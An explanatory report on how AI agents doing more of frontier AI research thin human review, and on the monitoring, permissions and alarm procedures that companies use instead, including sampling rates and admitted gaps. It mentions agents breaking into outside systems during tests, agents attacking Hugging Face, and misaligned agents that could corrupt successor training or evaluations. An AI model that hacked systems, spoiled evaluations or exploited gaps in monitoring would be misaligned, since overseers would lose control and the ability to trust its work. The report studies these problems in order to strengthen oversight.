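# Risks from Reduced Human Oversight of AI Research That Company Monitoring May Miss

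## What human oversight of AI research means

Human oversight of AI research means that people understand how new AI systems are made and use that understanding to direct and correct the work. AI research includes all the ideas, code, data, experiments, training, evaluation and safety work that go into a new system. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of this work at the frontier, and until recently their staff did nearly all of it. Early this year, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) described AI systems as an increasingly integral part of the research pipeline. Much of the work is now done by agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster to carry out tasks over many steps. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own model writes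 more than 90 per cent of the code that enters the company's codebase. Staff remain accountable for the results, but it is unclear how much of the work they can still vouch for.

### How a new model is made

The research produces a model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it does well on a vast set of examples. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits the everyday research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. This division roughly follows Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), a set of interviews with researchers about which parts of their work AI could take over. The large training run, the evaluation of the finished model and its release come after this everyday research.

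In a hypothetical case, a researcher suspects that adding worked solutions to the training data would make the next model better at mathematics. Many other ideas require the same limited computing power, so a research lead uses intuition about what has worked before to decide whether to test this one. The researcher writes the code for the experiment, and another engineer reviews it before it joins the shared codebase. Somebody gathers the solutions, removes duplicates and wrong answers, and reads a sample of the rest. The experiment trains small models across many machines, and whoever is on duty watches for signs of failure. The researcher then interprets the results, and colleagues critique the analysis or try to reproduce it.

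If the idea holds up, it goes into the large training run along with many others. Such a run can last for months and costs enough that someone senior approves it first. Monitoring the run takes practical skill, and Chan and colleagues mention rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Staff then test how the finished model behaves and what it can do, including dangerous things such as helping with cyberattacks. The company's leaders decide whether to release it. Pistillo and colleagues list chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees among the people who still make such major decisions.

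Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* divides a frontier company's research more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. The list includes decisions, such as whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that it leaves out safety-critical ones, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

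Much of the traditional checking was informal and happened as a by-product of doing the work. A researcher who had cleaned the data by hand knew its faults, and an engineer who had written the training code could often guess which part of it had caused an odd result. When an agent does the work instead, these checks disappear, even if every formal sign-off stays in place.

Some stages of research are more automated than others. Owen's interviewees thought engineering was easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and two years later the pattern still roughly holds. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have almost finished handing the execution of research to agents, while people still set the broad direction and make the consequential go or no-go decisions. People are therefore increasingly absent from the stages in between, which produce the evidence for those final decisions.

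### Understanding, control and the gap

Chan and colleagues define oversight of the research process as the extent to which an actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the outputs they want. They give reviewing AI-generated work for errors as an example of such control. Oversight requires both understanding and control. A researcher who can see a training run going wrong but has no authority to stop it lacks control. A manager who approves the run based on a summary she cannot judge has formal control, but it is hardly informed.

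The same paper adds some simple bookkeeping. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, given the volume of work, its error rate and the stakes. Oversight capacity is the expertise, time and tools available for the job. Achieved oversight is what people actually do with them. Then:

oversight gap = oversight demand − achieved oversight

Capacity limits what people can achieve, but it is not a term in the subtraction. A company may do much less than its capacity allows because checking takes money and time, or because the company is negligent.

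The gap can open without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose five engineers can each read 20 code changes a week carefully, for a total capacity of 100. Their colleagues write 90 changes a week, all of which need reading, and the engineers read them all, so the gap is zero. Then agents take over the coding and submit 400 changes a week, of the same quality and importance as before. Capacity is still 100, so the gap is now at least 300. If a deadline leads the engineers to read only 60, the gap grows to 340, even though capacity hasn't changed. But if the agents made so few mistakes that only one change in five needed a careful reader, demand would fall to 80 and the five engineers would have time to spare.

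Real research has no such convenient unit. People also disagree about how much oversight is worth the money and the loss of speed. Chan and colleagues avoid this disagreement by looking at changes in the demand for oversight without settling its absolute level. The gap is therefore useful for judging the direction of change, but not for deciding how many reviewers a company should hire.

### Review, monitoring and control measures

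Companies check and constrain agents in several ways that are easy to confuse. In human review, a person reads work and judges it. Monitoring is broader. People or, more often, other AI systems check what agents do, write or produce, and flag what looks like a problem. A control measure limits what an agent can do or how much harm it can cause, for example by denying it a permission, making it work on an isolated computer, or requiring a person's approval for an action.

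In the mathematics data example, an agent might now write the script that filters the worked solutions. In human review, an engineer reads the script, looks at a sample of the solutions it kept and checks whether this is the data the experiment needs. A monitor scans the record of the agent's actions and raises a flag if, say, the agent tries to open files unrelated to its task. A control measure prevents the agent from writing to the company's main training data. This restriction works even if nobody suspects a problem, but a flag does little until someone reads it, understands it and acts on it.

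Suppose the script, through an honest mistake, discards every solution longer than a page. The agent has broken no rule and accessed nothing off limits, so the control measure has nothing to block and a monitor that looks for misbehaviour has nothing to flag. The engineer who looks at the sample might notice that all the hard problems are missing.

A company can also build monitors that check quality. Pistillo and colleagues define review to include both watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their goals, plans and finished work. They add that public data exist mainly for AI monitoring. Outsiders therefore know much less about how companies check agents' work for mistakes than about how they check for misbehaviour.

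### Internal deployment

Companies use new AI agents in their own research before releasing them to the public, a practice called internal deployment. They have a clear commercial reason to do this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use a better AI system in its research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

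A model deployed internally may spend weeks writing code, preparing data and running tests for its successor before a committee decides whether to release it. Checks used to matter most at release, since a model on a company's own servers could do little harm to anyone. Outside checks have also tended to come this late. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) noted in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the American and British government AI safety institutes assessed models only before external deployment, and at that time had no mechanism for following the systems that companies used in their own research.

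A fault in an internal agent can also spread to later models. Pistillo and colleagues worry chiefly about misaligned agents, which have goals their developers did not intend. Such agents could shape the next model's training or spoil the tests meant to detect misalignment. The researchers' concern applies even if the agents are not vastly more capable than today's. A fault can spread without bad intent too, as when a filter drops hard problems from the training data unnoticed and this affects the next model.

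### The claim and where it came from

The central claim about weakening oversight is that people see less of the research as agents do more of it. Oversight then depends more on monitoring, and hazards that nobody designed the monitoring to find stay hidden.

Each link in this argument is an empirical question, and any of them could fail. Agents may write nine-tenths of the code while people still make every choice that matters, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that counts of code and agent hours have an uncertain relation to research progress. People may read a smaller share of the work and catch just as many problems, if they choose well what to read. Companies may rely more on monitoring, and the monitoring may be good enough. A hazard that no monitor flags may still be discovered when a colleague fails to reproduce a result or a later test goes wrong. The consequences then depend on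 how long the discovery took and how much other work relied on the mistake. Evidence for one link does little to establish the next. Even if a company proved that agents write its code, an outsider would still not know whether anything harmful had gone undetected.

The worry predates today's agents. In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human ...". This includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it covers an agent that builds its own successor. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize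 in computing. In a follow-up, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, IDAIS asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines.

A year later, Clymer and colleagues, who drew on a two-day workshop with 20 participants, observed that the criteria for meaningful human approval remained unclear. A person who clicks "approve" under an agent's own summary of a proposed training run has given explicit approval but may have understood almost nothing about the run. They also stated much of this report's claim: without countermeasures, automation could reduce effective human oversight and make accidents, misuse and misalignment harder to identify. They asked that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested by the time agents automate most internal research.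 They defined that point as when doing without agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers.

By September 2026, people inside the companies were also raising the concern. Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, warn that people who take less part in the research could lose both the opportunities and the expertise needed to find and fix problems.

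### How automation could strengthen oversight

Chan, Padarath and colleagues give equal space to the possibility that AI agents could improve oversight. Agents leave extensive logs of what they did, often with written reasoning, and researchers can record the activity inside the model as it works. Human colleagues leave no comparable record. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with staff. Agents that take over routine coding and experiments free researchers to spend more time on checking. AI could also speed up the development of better oversight tools, and more capable systems might make fewer mistakes than people do, which would reduce the need for oversight.

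The paper draws an analogy with the history of programming. Developers once wrote assembly code, which spells out individual machine instructions. Higher-level languages handled that detail for them and let them write far more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended. Few programmers today inspect the underlying machine code, and this mostly does no harm. The comparison is fair up to a point. A compiler, which translates the code, follows fixed rules and rarely errs, though the authors concede that its rare bugs can be subtle. An agent that chooses how to clean a dataset is making judgements, and people lack comparable experience of when those can go unchecked.

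But the same paper also lists ways automation could widen the gap. Automated research may produce results that are hard for people to follow. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose their hands-on knowledge of the code. Agents may make more errors than people, or score well on a task in ways its designers did not intend, and they produce more work per hour for somebody to check. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision, since the next model could be a much larger jump than the last.

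Much of the disagreement stems from the difference between the capacity for oversight and the oversight actually achieved. Fuller records and freed hours add to capacity, but logs don't close an oversight gap if nobody reads them. The records can also be unreliable, because a model's written reasoning can mislead or rationalise after the fact. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in a footnote that researchers might spend the freed hours making AI more capable, which could increase the demand for oversight again. Writing in March 2026, they had little data to settle the matter, and one of the unknowns they listed was how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

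## How human review thins out as AI does more of the work

Human review declines as AI does more of the work, for four reasons. Agents produce more work than people can read, reviewers lose the detailed knowledge they need to judge it, reviewers come to trust output that is usually right, and companies gain more from speed than from careful reading. The evidence is strongest for the first reason, because companies track how much code is produced and how many hours agents run, and weakest for the last.

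### How much of the work agents do

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also claimed 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 per cent covers only lines that reached production. The 80 per cent figure may be too low, because the company cannot trace every line that Claude wrote and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

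The amount of code has grown too. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, after four years at a flat rate. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company suspects that this was also too high. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. For review, though, the number of lines matters more than the productivity gain, because somebody has to read each line, or decide not to, whether or not it contributes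 to progress.

OpenAI measures agents' working time instead. By mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. The ratio is a poor guide to output, because an agent can do a day's human work in minutes or run for hours without achieving anything. It also misses some agent use, and OpenAI's "researchers" include project managers and infrastructure staff. But it gives a sense of the supervisory load, since each person has on average about three agent-workdays to follow each day on top of their own work.

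In September Anthropic published a prototype index of how far AI has taken over each piece of research. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. At AL3 Claude does large portions of a task under close direction. AL3 and AL4 together cover more than 90 per cent of the research, and none of the work that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

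Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, so it can only reflect what staff and agents recorded. It also doesn't measure how well anyone supervises. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that a person can meet the definition of "leads" without understanding the work.

### More work than people can read

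Suppose a company's reviewers have 100 hours a week, enough to spend an hour on each of 100 code changes. Output then rises to 800 changes a week, but the reviewers still have only 100 hours. They can review 100 changes as carefully as before, 12.5 per cent of the total, and approve the rest without reading them, or they can spend seven and a half minutes on each of the 800.

Spreading review time evenly across changes is probably worse than it sounds, because a reviewer has to work out what a change is for and what other code it affects before she can find anything wrong with it. That alone might take seven minutes. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bacchelli and Bird in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty. Reading a few changes properly is better, provided reviewers can tell which ones matter, but often they can't. The script described earlier,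 which discarded every solution longer than a page, would have looked like routine cleanup.

Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck as the company pushes more code through. It explains this with Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up limit the whole.

In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for a class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use the company's models. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. Even someone who could review code ten times as fast as they could write it would need almost five months to check the fixes. Anthropic reports that the errors fell by a factor of a thousand, so the fixes evidently worked, but it is much less likely that anyone could have vouched for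 each one.

Companies can expand review capacity by hiring more reviewers or by having AI systems do some of the reviewing, as Claude now does for every proposed change at Anthropic. But qualified engineers are scarce, so companies can hardly hire eight times as many.

### Review in open-source AI projects

No frontier company has published measures of how well its staff understand agents' work. Bodkin and colleagues therefore studied open-source projects, where anyone can see who reviewed what. They collected data on 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

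Contributors to these projects submit each change as a pull request, which others can review before somebody merges it. The researchers studied between 54,000 and 162,000 merged requests per quarter. They counted only reviews that arrived within eight weeks, so that recent requests would not appear less reviewed just because they were new. To identify AI-written changes, they looked for traces that coding tools leave, such as a line naming the tool as co-author. By the second quarter of 2026, 17 per cent of requests carried such a trace, which is a minimum for the AI-written share because many tools leave none.

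The researchers treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 requests in one quarter. They call these accounts "fleet operators" because they assume that people who submit so many changes use automation. The table compares the groups at the beginning and end of the study. The pooled rate counts every request equally. The weighted rate is an average across repositories, weighted by how many core contributors each has, so that a few very busy repositories don't dominate it.

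| Merged changes | Reviewed by a person (pooled) | Reviewed by a person (weighted) | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77–78% | 70–74% | 3.96 |
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected, June 2026 | 79% | 78% | 1.82 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected, June 2026 | 71% | 78% | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts, early 2024 | 44–55% | 37–45% | 1.35–2.23 |
| Fleet accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 44% | 0.80 |

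For ordinary accounts, the chance that a person reviews a change at all has barely changed. In the pooled figures, people were less likely to review AI-written changes, with a median gap of 8 percentage points over the study period. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributors, so it seems to come from a few high-volume repositories. Most projects do not appear to have different review standards for AI code and other code.

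The share of heavily automated accounts' merged changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to a fifth by June 2026, while these accounts grew from 5 to 15 per cent of all merged changes. But the same weighting removes this decline too, although the margins of error are very wide. In repositories that were active throughout the study period, the review rate for these accounts was about 40 per cent. The researchers picked the accounts by volume alone, so some may run conventional automation that doesn't involve AI agents.

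The drop in comments is more robust. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of the early 2024 rate for changes without detected AI use and to 36 per cent for AI-assisted ones. In repositories active throughout, the figures were 52 and 36 per cent, so a changing mix of projects cannot explain the decline.

The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 in June 2026. Reviewers left about 1.1 comments on each, down from 1.4. Most of the fall in comments per line therefore came from changes getting longer without attracting more comments. AI-assisted changes averaged about 770 lines and also received 1.1 comments. People seem to give each change roughly the same attention regardless of its length.

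In the repositories active throughout the period, people reviewed about 17,800 changes from ordinary accounts in June 2026, up from about 11,500 a month in early 2024, but their reviews did not keep pace with the number of changes.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read every line and have nothing to say, especially if the code is good. The line counts include machine-generated files and copied libraries that nobody would read closely in any year. The comment counts leave out reviewers' closing summaries and anything an AI reviewer pointed out before a person reviewed the code. Bodkin and colleagues therefore call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention. They also note that open-source projects differ from frontier companies in important ways, including incentives to make AI contributions less visible. A company where AI writes four-fifths of the code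 might have stricter review than these projects, or much less review.

### Losing the knowledge that review requires

More reviewers would not help if they could no longer judge what they read. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for the operators of automated industrial processes. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date picture of the process, and operators acquire both by running it themselves. Automation therefore leaves them out of practice when they have to handle the hardest cases. Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because operators step in less often and get even less practice.

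Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would have needed two or three days. Using Claude was the right way to handle an emergency, but the engineer missed what she would have learned about the training system by tracing the fault herself.

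Colleagues used to learn about problems in each other's work partly by helping one another. OpenAI reports that several teams which held office hours for researchers with failing experiments have seen attendance decline this year, and one has stopped holding them. Posts in one of its main internal channels for technical help have also fallen. The experts who ran the office hours heard about faults in many experiments and could notice when different teams had run into the same one. OpenAI treats the decline as the removal of a bottleneck, which it surely is for the researchers who needed help, but it also gives the experts fewer chances to notice shared faults. An Anthropic employee similarly said that the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other created "a little mutual awareness", and that people now ask Claude instead.

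Another Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. A third said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The company chose these remarks from internal discussions, so they cannot show how common these experiences are.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin ran randomised experiments on developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI in these experiments impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, and did not make them significantly more efficient on average. This is directly relevant to oversight because a reviewer's work is mostly reading code and finding faults in it.

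Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports only part of Bainbridge's argument. The developers failed to learn something new, but Bainbridge also worried about experts losing skills they already have. An engineer who built a training system by hand in 2023 may remain a good judge of it for years. The experiment is more relevant to a successor who has only worked on the system with an agent, and to the many parts of the codebase that are new to everyone. Shen and Tamkin recommend adopting AI carefully, in ways that preserve skills, particularly where safety is at stake, which implies that the loss is not inevitable.

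A research lead has never read every line of code her team wrote. She can supervise through her grasp of the design and the results, as long as somebody who knows the details can warn her when the code diverges from the design. People could supervise agents in the same way and leave the code to them. But if agents do all the detailed work, the lead also depends on them to warn her.

### Trust in work that is usually right

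A reviewer who finds a fault in every fifth change has good reason to keep looking. After two hundred good changes in a row, careful reading starts to seem like a waste of a reviewer's time, and for most changes it is. But review is meant to catch the rare bad change, and she can't tell which one that is until she reads it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. An engineer who signs off on an agent's work may feel less accountable than someone who would previously have written it themselves, although the company holds both responsible.

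Some researchers say they now rarely read the code their models write. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of model-driven work. An OpenAI researcher who writes under the name roon says staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra, the company's newest model, to read what the first one produced. He says people still read the code one or one and a half model generations ago. If this is typical, the habit disappeared within months. But these are two people at one company, and nobody has published a count of how many researchers still read the code.

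The harder problem is telling whether the trust is misplaced. Relying on good work is reasonable, and Anthropic has figures suggesting that Claude's work is good. Staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the most open-ended tasks. The company takes this as evidence that the code works, but it could also mean that staff look less closely, since people who don't read the code have fewer reasons to interrupt. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar point, that intervention rates don't show whether a person understands the code or simply reacts when the output looks wrong.

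Anthropic also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 per cent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, and one criterion is that the user did not need to correct anything. A session with an unnoticed fault could therefore count as a success.

A company could find out whether reading less is a good idea by continuing to read a random sample of changes with full care, even when everything seems fine. The fault rate in the sample would show how much to trust the rest. Without such a sample, the company gradually loses the information it needs to make that judgment.

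### Speed and careful reading

Careful reading that turns up no problems can be worthwhile, but it leaves almost no trace, while everyone can see a merged change or a finished experiment. The companies' published measures also favor visible output. Anthropic and OpenAI report code per contributor, experiments, agent use and task success, but as Bodkin and colleagues note, none of these measures how well the staff understand the work.

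Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write. There is no reason to doubt this, but reviewers can still feel pressure to approve code quickly when colleagues are waiting, agents are idle, and a competitor is training its next model. Anthropic accurately calls human review a "bottleneck", but the word also makes reading the code sound like a delay.

Some people at the companies describe reducing routine supervision as the goal. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a ladder of AI adoption in July and placed Anthropic on its third step, "pushing toward 4". On the third step, people manage by exception, getting involved only when something seems to need them. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither step includes a check that people understand what the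 agents produce.

Idle computing power also costs money, and research organisations are quick to use it. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work with Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week the computing power allocated to models of its class fell by a further 59 per cent in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed. Slowing one project does not by itself give people more time to review work if another project uses the freed computing power within days.

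Companies do sometimes put safety before speed. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But that was a conspicuous incident, and thin review causes no incident until a missed fault does damage, so companies rarely have an obvious moment to stop and catch up on reading. This is still an argument from incentives, because no company has published how long its reviewers spend on a change or what happens to those who delay a project to read more closely.

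### Whether better code needs less review

Less human review does not necessarily widen the oversight gap if agents make few enough mistakes. Anthropic says many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Staff did not fully agree, but the company expects Claude to write better code than its engineers within the year.

Suppose reviewers spend 100 hours a week reading all 100 of the original changes, 8 of which have a serious fault. If careful reading catches three-quarters of the faults, two slip through each week. With 800 changes of the same quality and the same hours of review, there are 64 faults. Reviewers can read only 100 of the changes, chosen at random, so they catch about six faults and miss about 58. To get back to two missed faults a week, the fault rate would have to fall from 8 per cent to less than 0.3 per cent,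 a 29-fold improvement. An eightfold improvement would keep the total number of faults at eight, but about seven would still get through because reviewers read only an eighth of the changes.

Choosing carefully which changes to review helps, but less than one might hope. Even if reviewers could pick 100 changes that contained half of all the faults, the fault rate would still have to fall twentyfold, and AI code that is only as good as human code would not lower it at all.

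The calculation leaves out any faults that tests or AI reviewers would catch, and it assumes that the company wants no more missed faults than before. The company might reasonably accept more in exchange for eight times the output. If it only wanted to keep the share of faulty changes constant, a 3.6-fold improvement would be enough. Accepting more missed faults may make sense for an internal website, where users notice faults quickly and engineers can fix them the same day. It is much harder to justify for training data or the safety tests of the next model, where a single fault can affect everything built on it.

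Longer tasks also still need a lot of human help. OpenAI found that over the last six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Success rates rose over a similar period, but the company says that agents still require significant steering, especially on complex work. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain ones. An intervention might also be a clarification that any new colleague would have needed. Even so, the finding weakens the argument for less review, because human attention was part of why the finished work was good. The two companies' success rates are also not comparable, because OpenAI counts tasks that succeeded with help, whereas Anthropic counts only sessions that needed no correction.

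Review also leaves at least one other person who knows what a change does, a benefit that better code does not replace. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues in which participation in review predicted software quality, measured by defects after release, in three open-source projects. Humans wrote the code in those projects, so the relationship may be weaker for agents' work. But even flawless code has to fit a purpose, and people who have never read it would struggle to notice when that purpose has changed. Companies could preserve this understanding in other ways, such as better documentation or the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

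Reducing human review is easiest to justify for routine code with thorough tests, where a fault soon breaks something. It is harder to justify for data, experiments and evaluations, where a fault can produce a number that looks normal.

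## What company monitoring watches and what it can catch

As people read less of the work, companies rely more on automated checks. In documents from 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI describe four layers of safeguards: code review, monitoring of what agents do and write, permissions and isolation, and procedures for getting alarms to someone who can act on them. Outsiders can verify little in these documents. The safeguards changed considerably over the summer, after both companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

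### Code review

According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, people and a Claude model both review code before it enters a shared codebase at the company. The AI reviewer looks for common errors, obvious security holes and mismatches between the stated purpose of a change and its actual effects. Separate automatic tests check fixed security rules, for instance that two machines that should not exchange data still can't. These checks happen before the change merges, when faults are easy to fix.

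Code review covers infrastructure better than research. The reviewed codebases contain the large majority of the nontrivial code that Anthropic uses directly to develop models, but only some of its research code. A script for a single experiment may never go through this review, and the faulty data-filtering script in the earlier example could easily have been such a script.

AI reviewers find faults that people miss. Anthropic tested its reviewer on past changes and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, before they reached users. Skilled engineers and the tests of the time had missed every one of those bugs. An AI reviewer also doesn't get tired, and it can read every change when people no longer can.

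But Anthropic's sample includes only bugs that caused an incident somebody noticed, and many bugs in research code never cause one. An AI reviewer is also less useful the more often it flags sound code, which an estimate of bugs caught doesn't measure. Even so, a check that removes a third of the serious bugs that human review misses is well worth having.

### Monitoring of actions and reasoning

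Anthropic's main system for monitoring its own agents reviews records of internal sessions after the fact. Two monitors, both Claude models, read the records and flag reasoning or actions that look dangerous, reckless or dishonest. One reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which normally includes the instructions and the session so far. The April report gives the shares below for most internal users. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentator's guide to the company's next risk report, lists the same shares for the period to July.

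| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, in the most common agent software | Response and reasoning | All |
| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response and reasoning | 5% |
| Consequential actions in the most common agent software | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
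| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02% |

The second monitor also reads whatever the first one flags. Sampling works better than you might expect from some of these numbers, because most sessions contain many actions. If the monitor picks a quarter of the actions at random, it has a 99.7 per cent chance of picking at least one from a session with 20 consequential actions. Its prompt then includes much of what came before that action. If it picks only 0.2 per cent of the actions, the chance for the same session is about 4 per cent.

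These monitors did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Training had its own monitors. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents but has not published updated figures. The April report also acknowledges weaknesses that the company keeps out of the public version.

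OpenAI's newer system works while the agent is running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (the small piece of text a model produces at each step). The detectors pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

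OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. Previously its monitoring concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not cover all other work with tools. The new system adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work uses, although the figure varies widely. Because of this overhead, a company might prefer to monitor only a sample of the work.

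OpenAI also built a monitor for agents that work alone for hours or days, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Each step of a long task can look acceptable while the steps together produce a result the user would never have approved, so the monitor reviews the whole session as it develops and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to those same failures, so the replay was an easier test than new failures would be.

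### Permissions and isolation

Anthropic runs its most autonomous internal agents either in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, or with a classifier that blocks actions it rates as unsafe. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and a second employee has to approve access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI requires stronger isolation for work that runs code written by a model, and it designed its network controls so that a single failure should not open a route to the internet. Its strictest rules apply to Astra and to cybersecurity work. In mid-August, a significant number of Astra jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet those rules.

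Most of these measures compare a request, such as an attempt to open a connection, with a fixed rule. A refused request may leave only a line in a log. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, Anthropic's newer classifier for evaluations blocks the action, and it also ends the task and alerts a person.

In its April report, Anthropic said it had not tested the sandboxes and blocking classifiers around its internal agents against the serious risks covered in the report. It expected these safeguards to reduce those risks only slightly. Anthropic later concluded that its evaluations had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

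### Who responds to an alarm

If OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. The work could continue for an hour after detection even if everyone keeps to the schedule, but pausing it when staff are unsure is a good rule.

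In OpenAI's long-running sessions, the user is the first to see an alarm and decides whether the agent may continue. The user probably knows the task best, but also has the most to gain from letting the agent finish.

Automated systems filter and summarize Anthropic's alarms, and researchers then read about 50 sessions a week, which is very few for a company with tens of thousands of agents working at once. If the researchers find something strange, they report it on Slack, and staff decide how much effort to put into investigating it. They are less likely to pursue a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. As of April, Anthropic had not evaluated how well these investigations work, and it thought they might miss subtler problems where the evidence was ambiguous.

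Automated monitoring can raise more alarms than people can review carefully. Anthropic uses automated checks to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning, and a person had to rule on each environment the checks flagged. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and in April it froze changes for about a month to catch up. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some genuine alarms as false, which kept faulty environments in training longer than they should have been.

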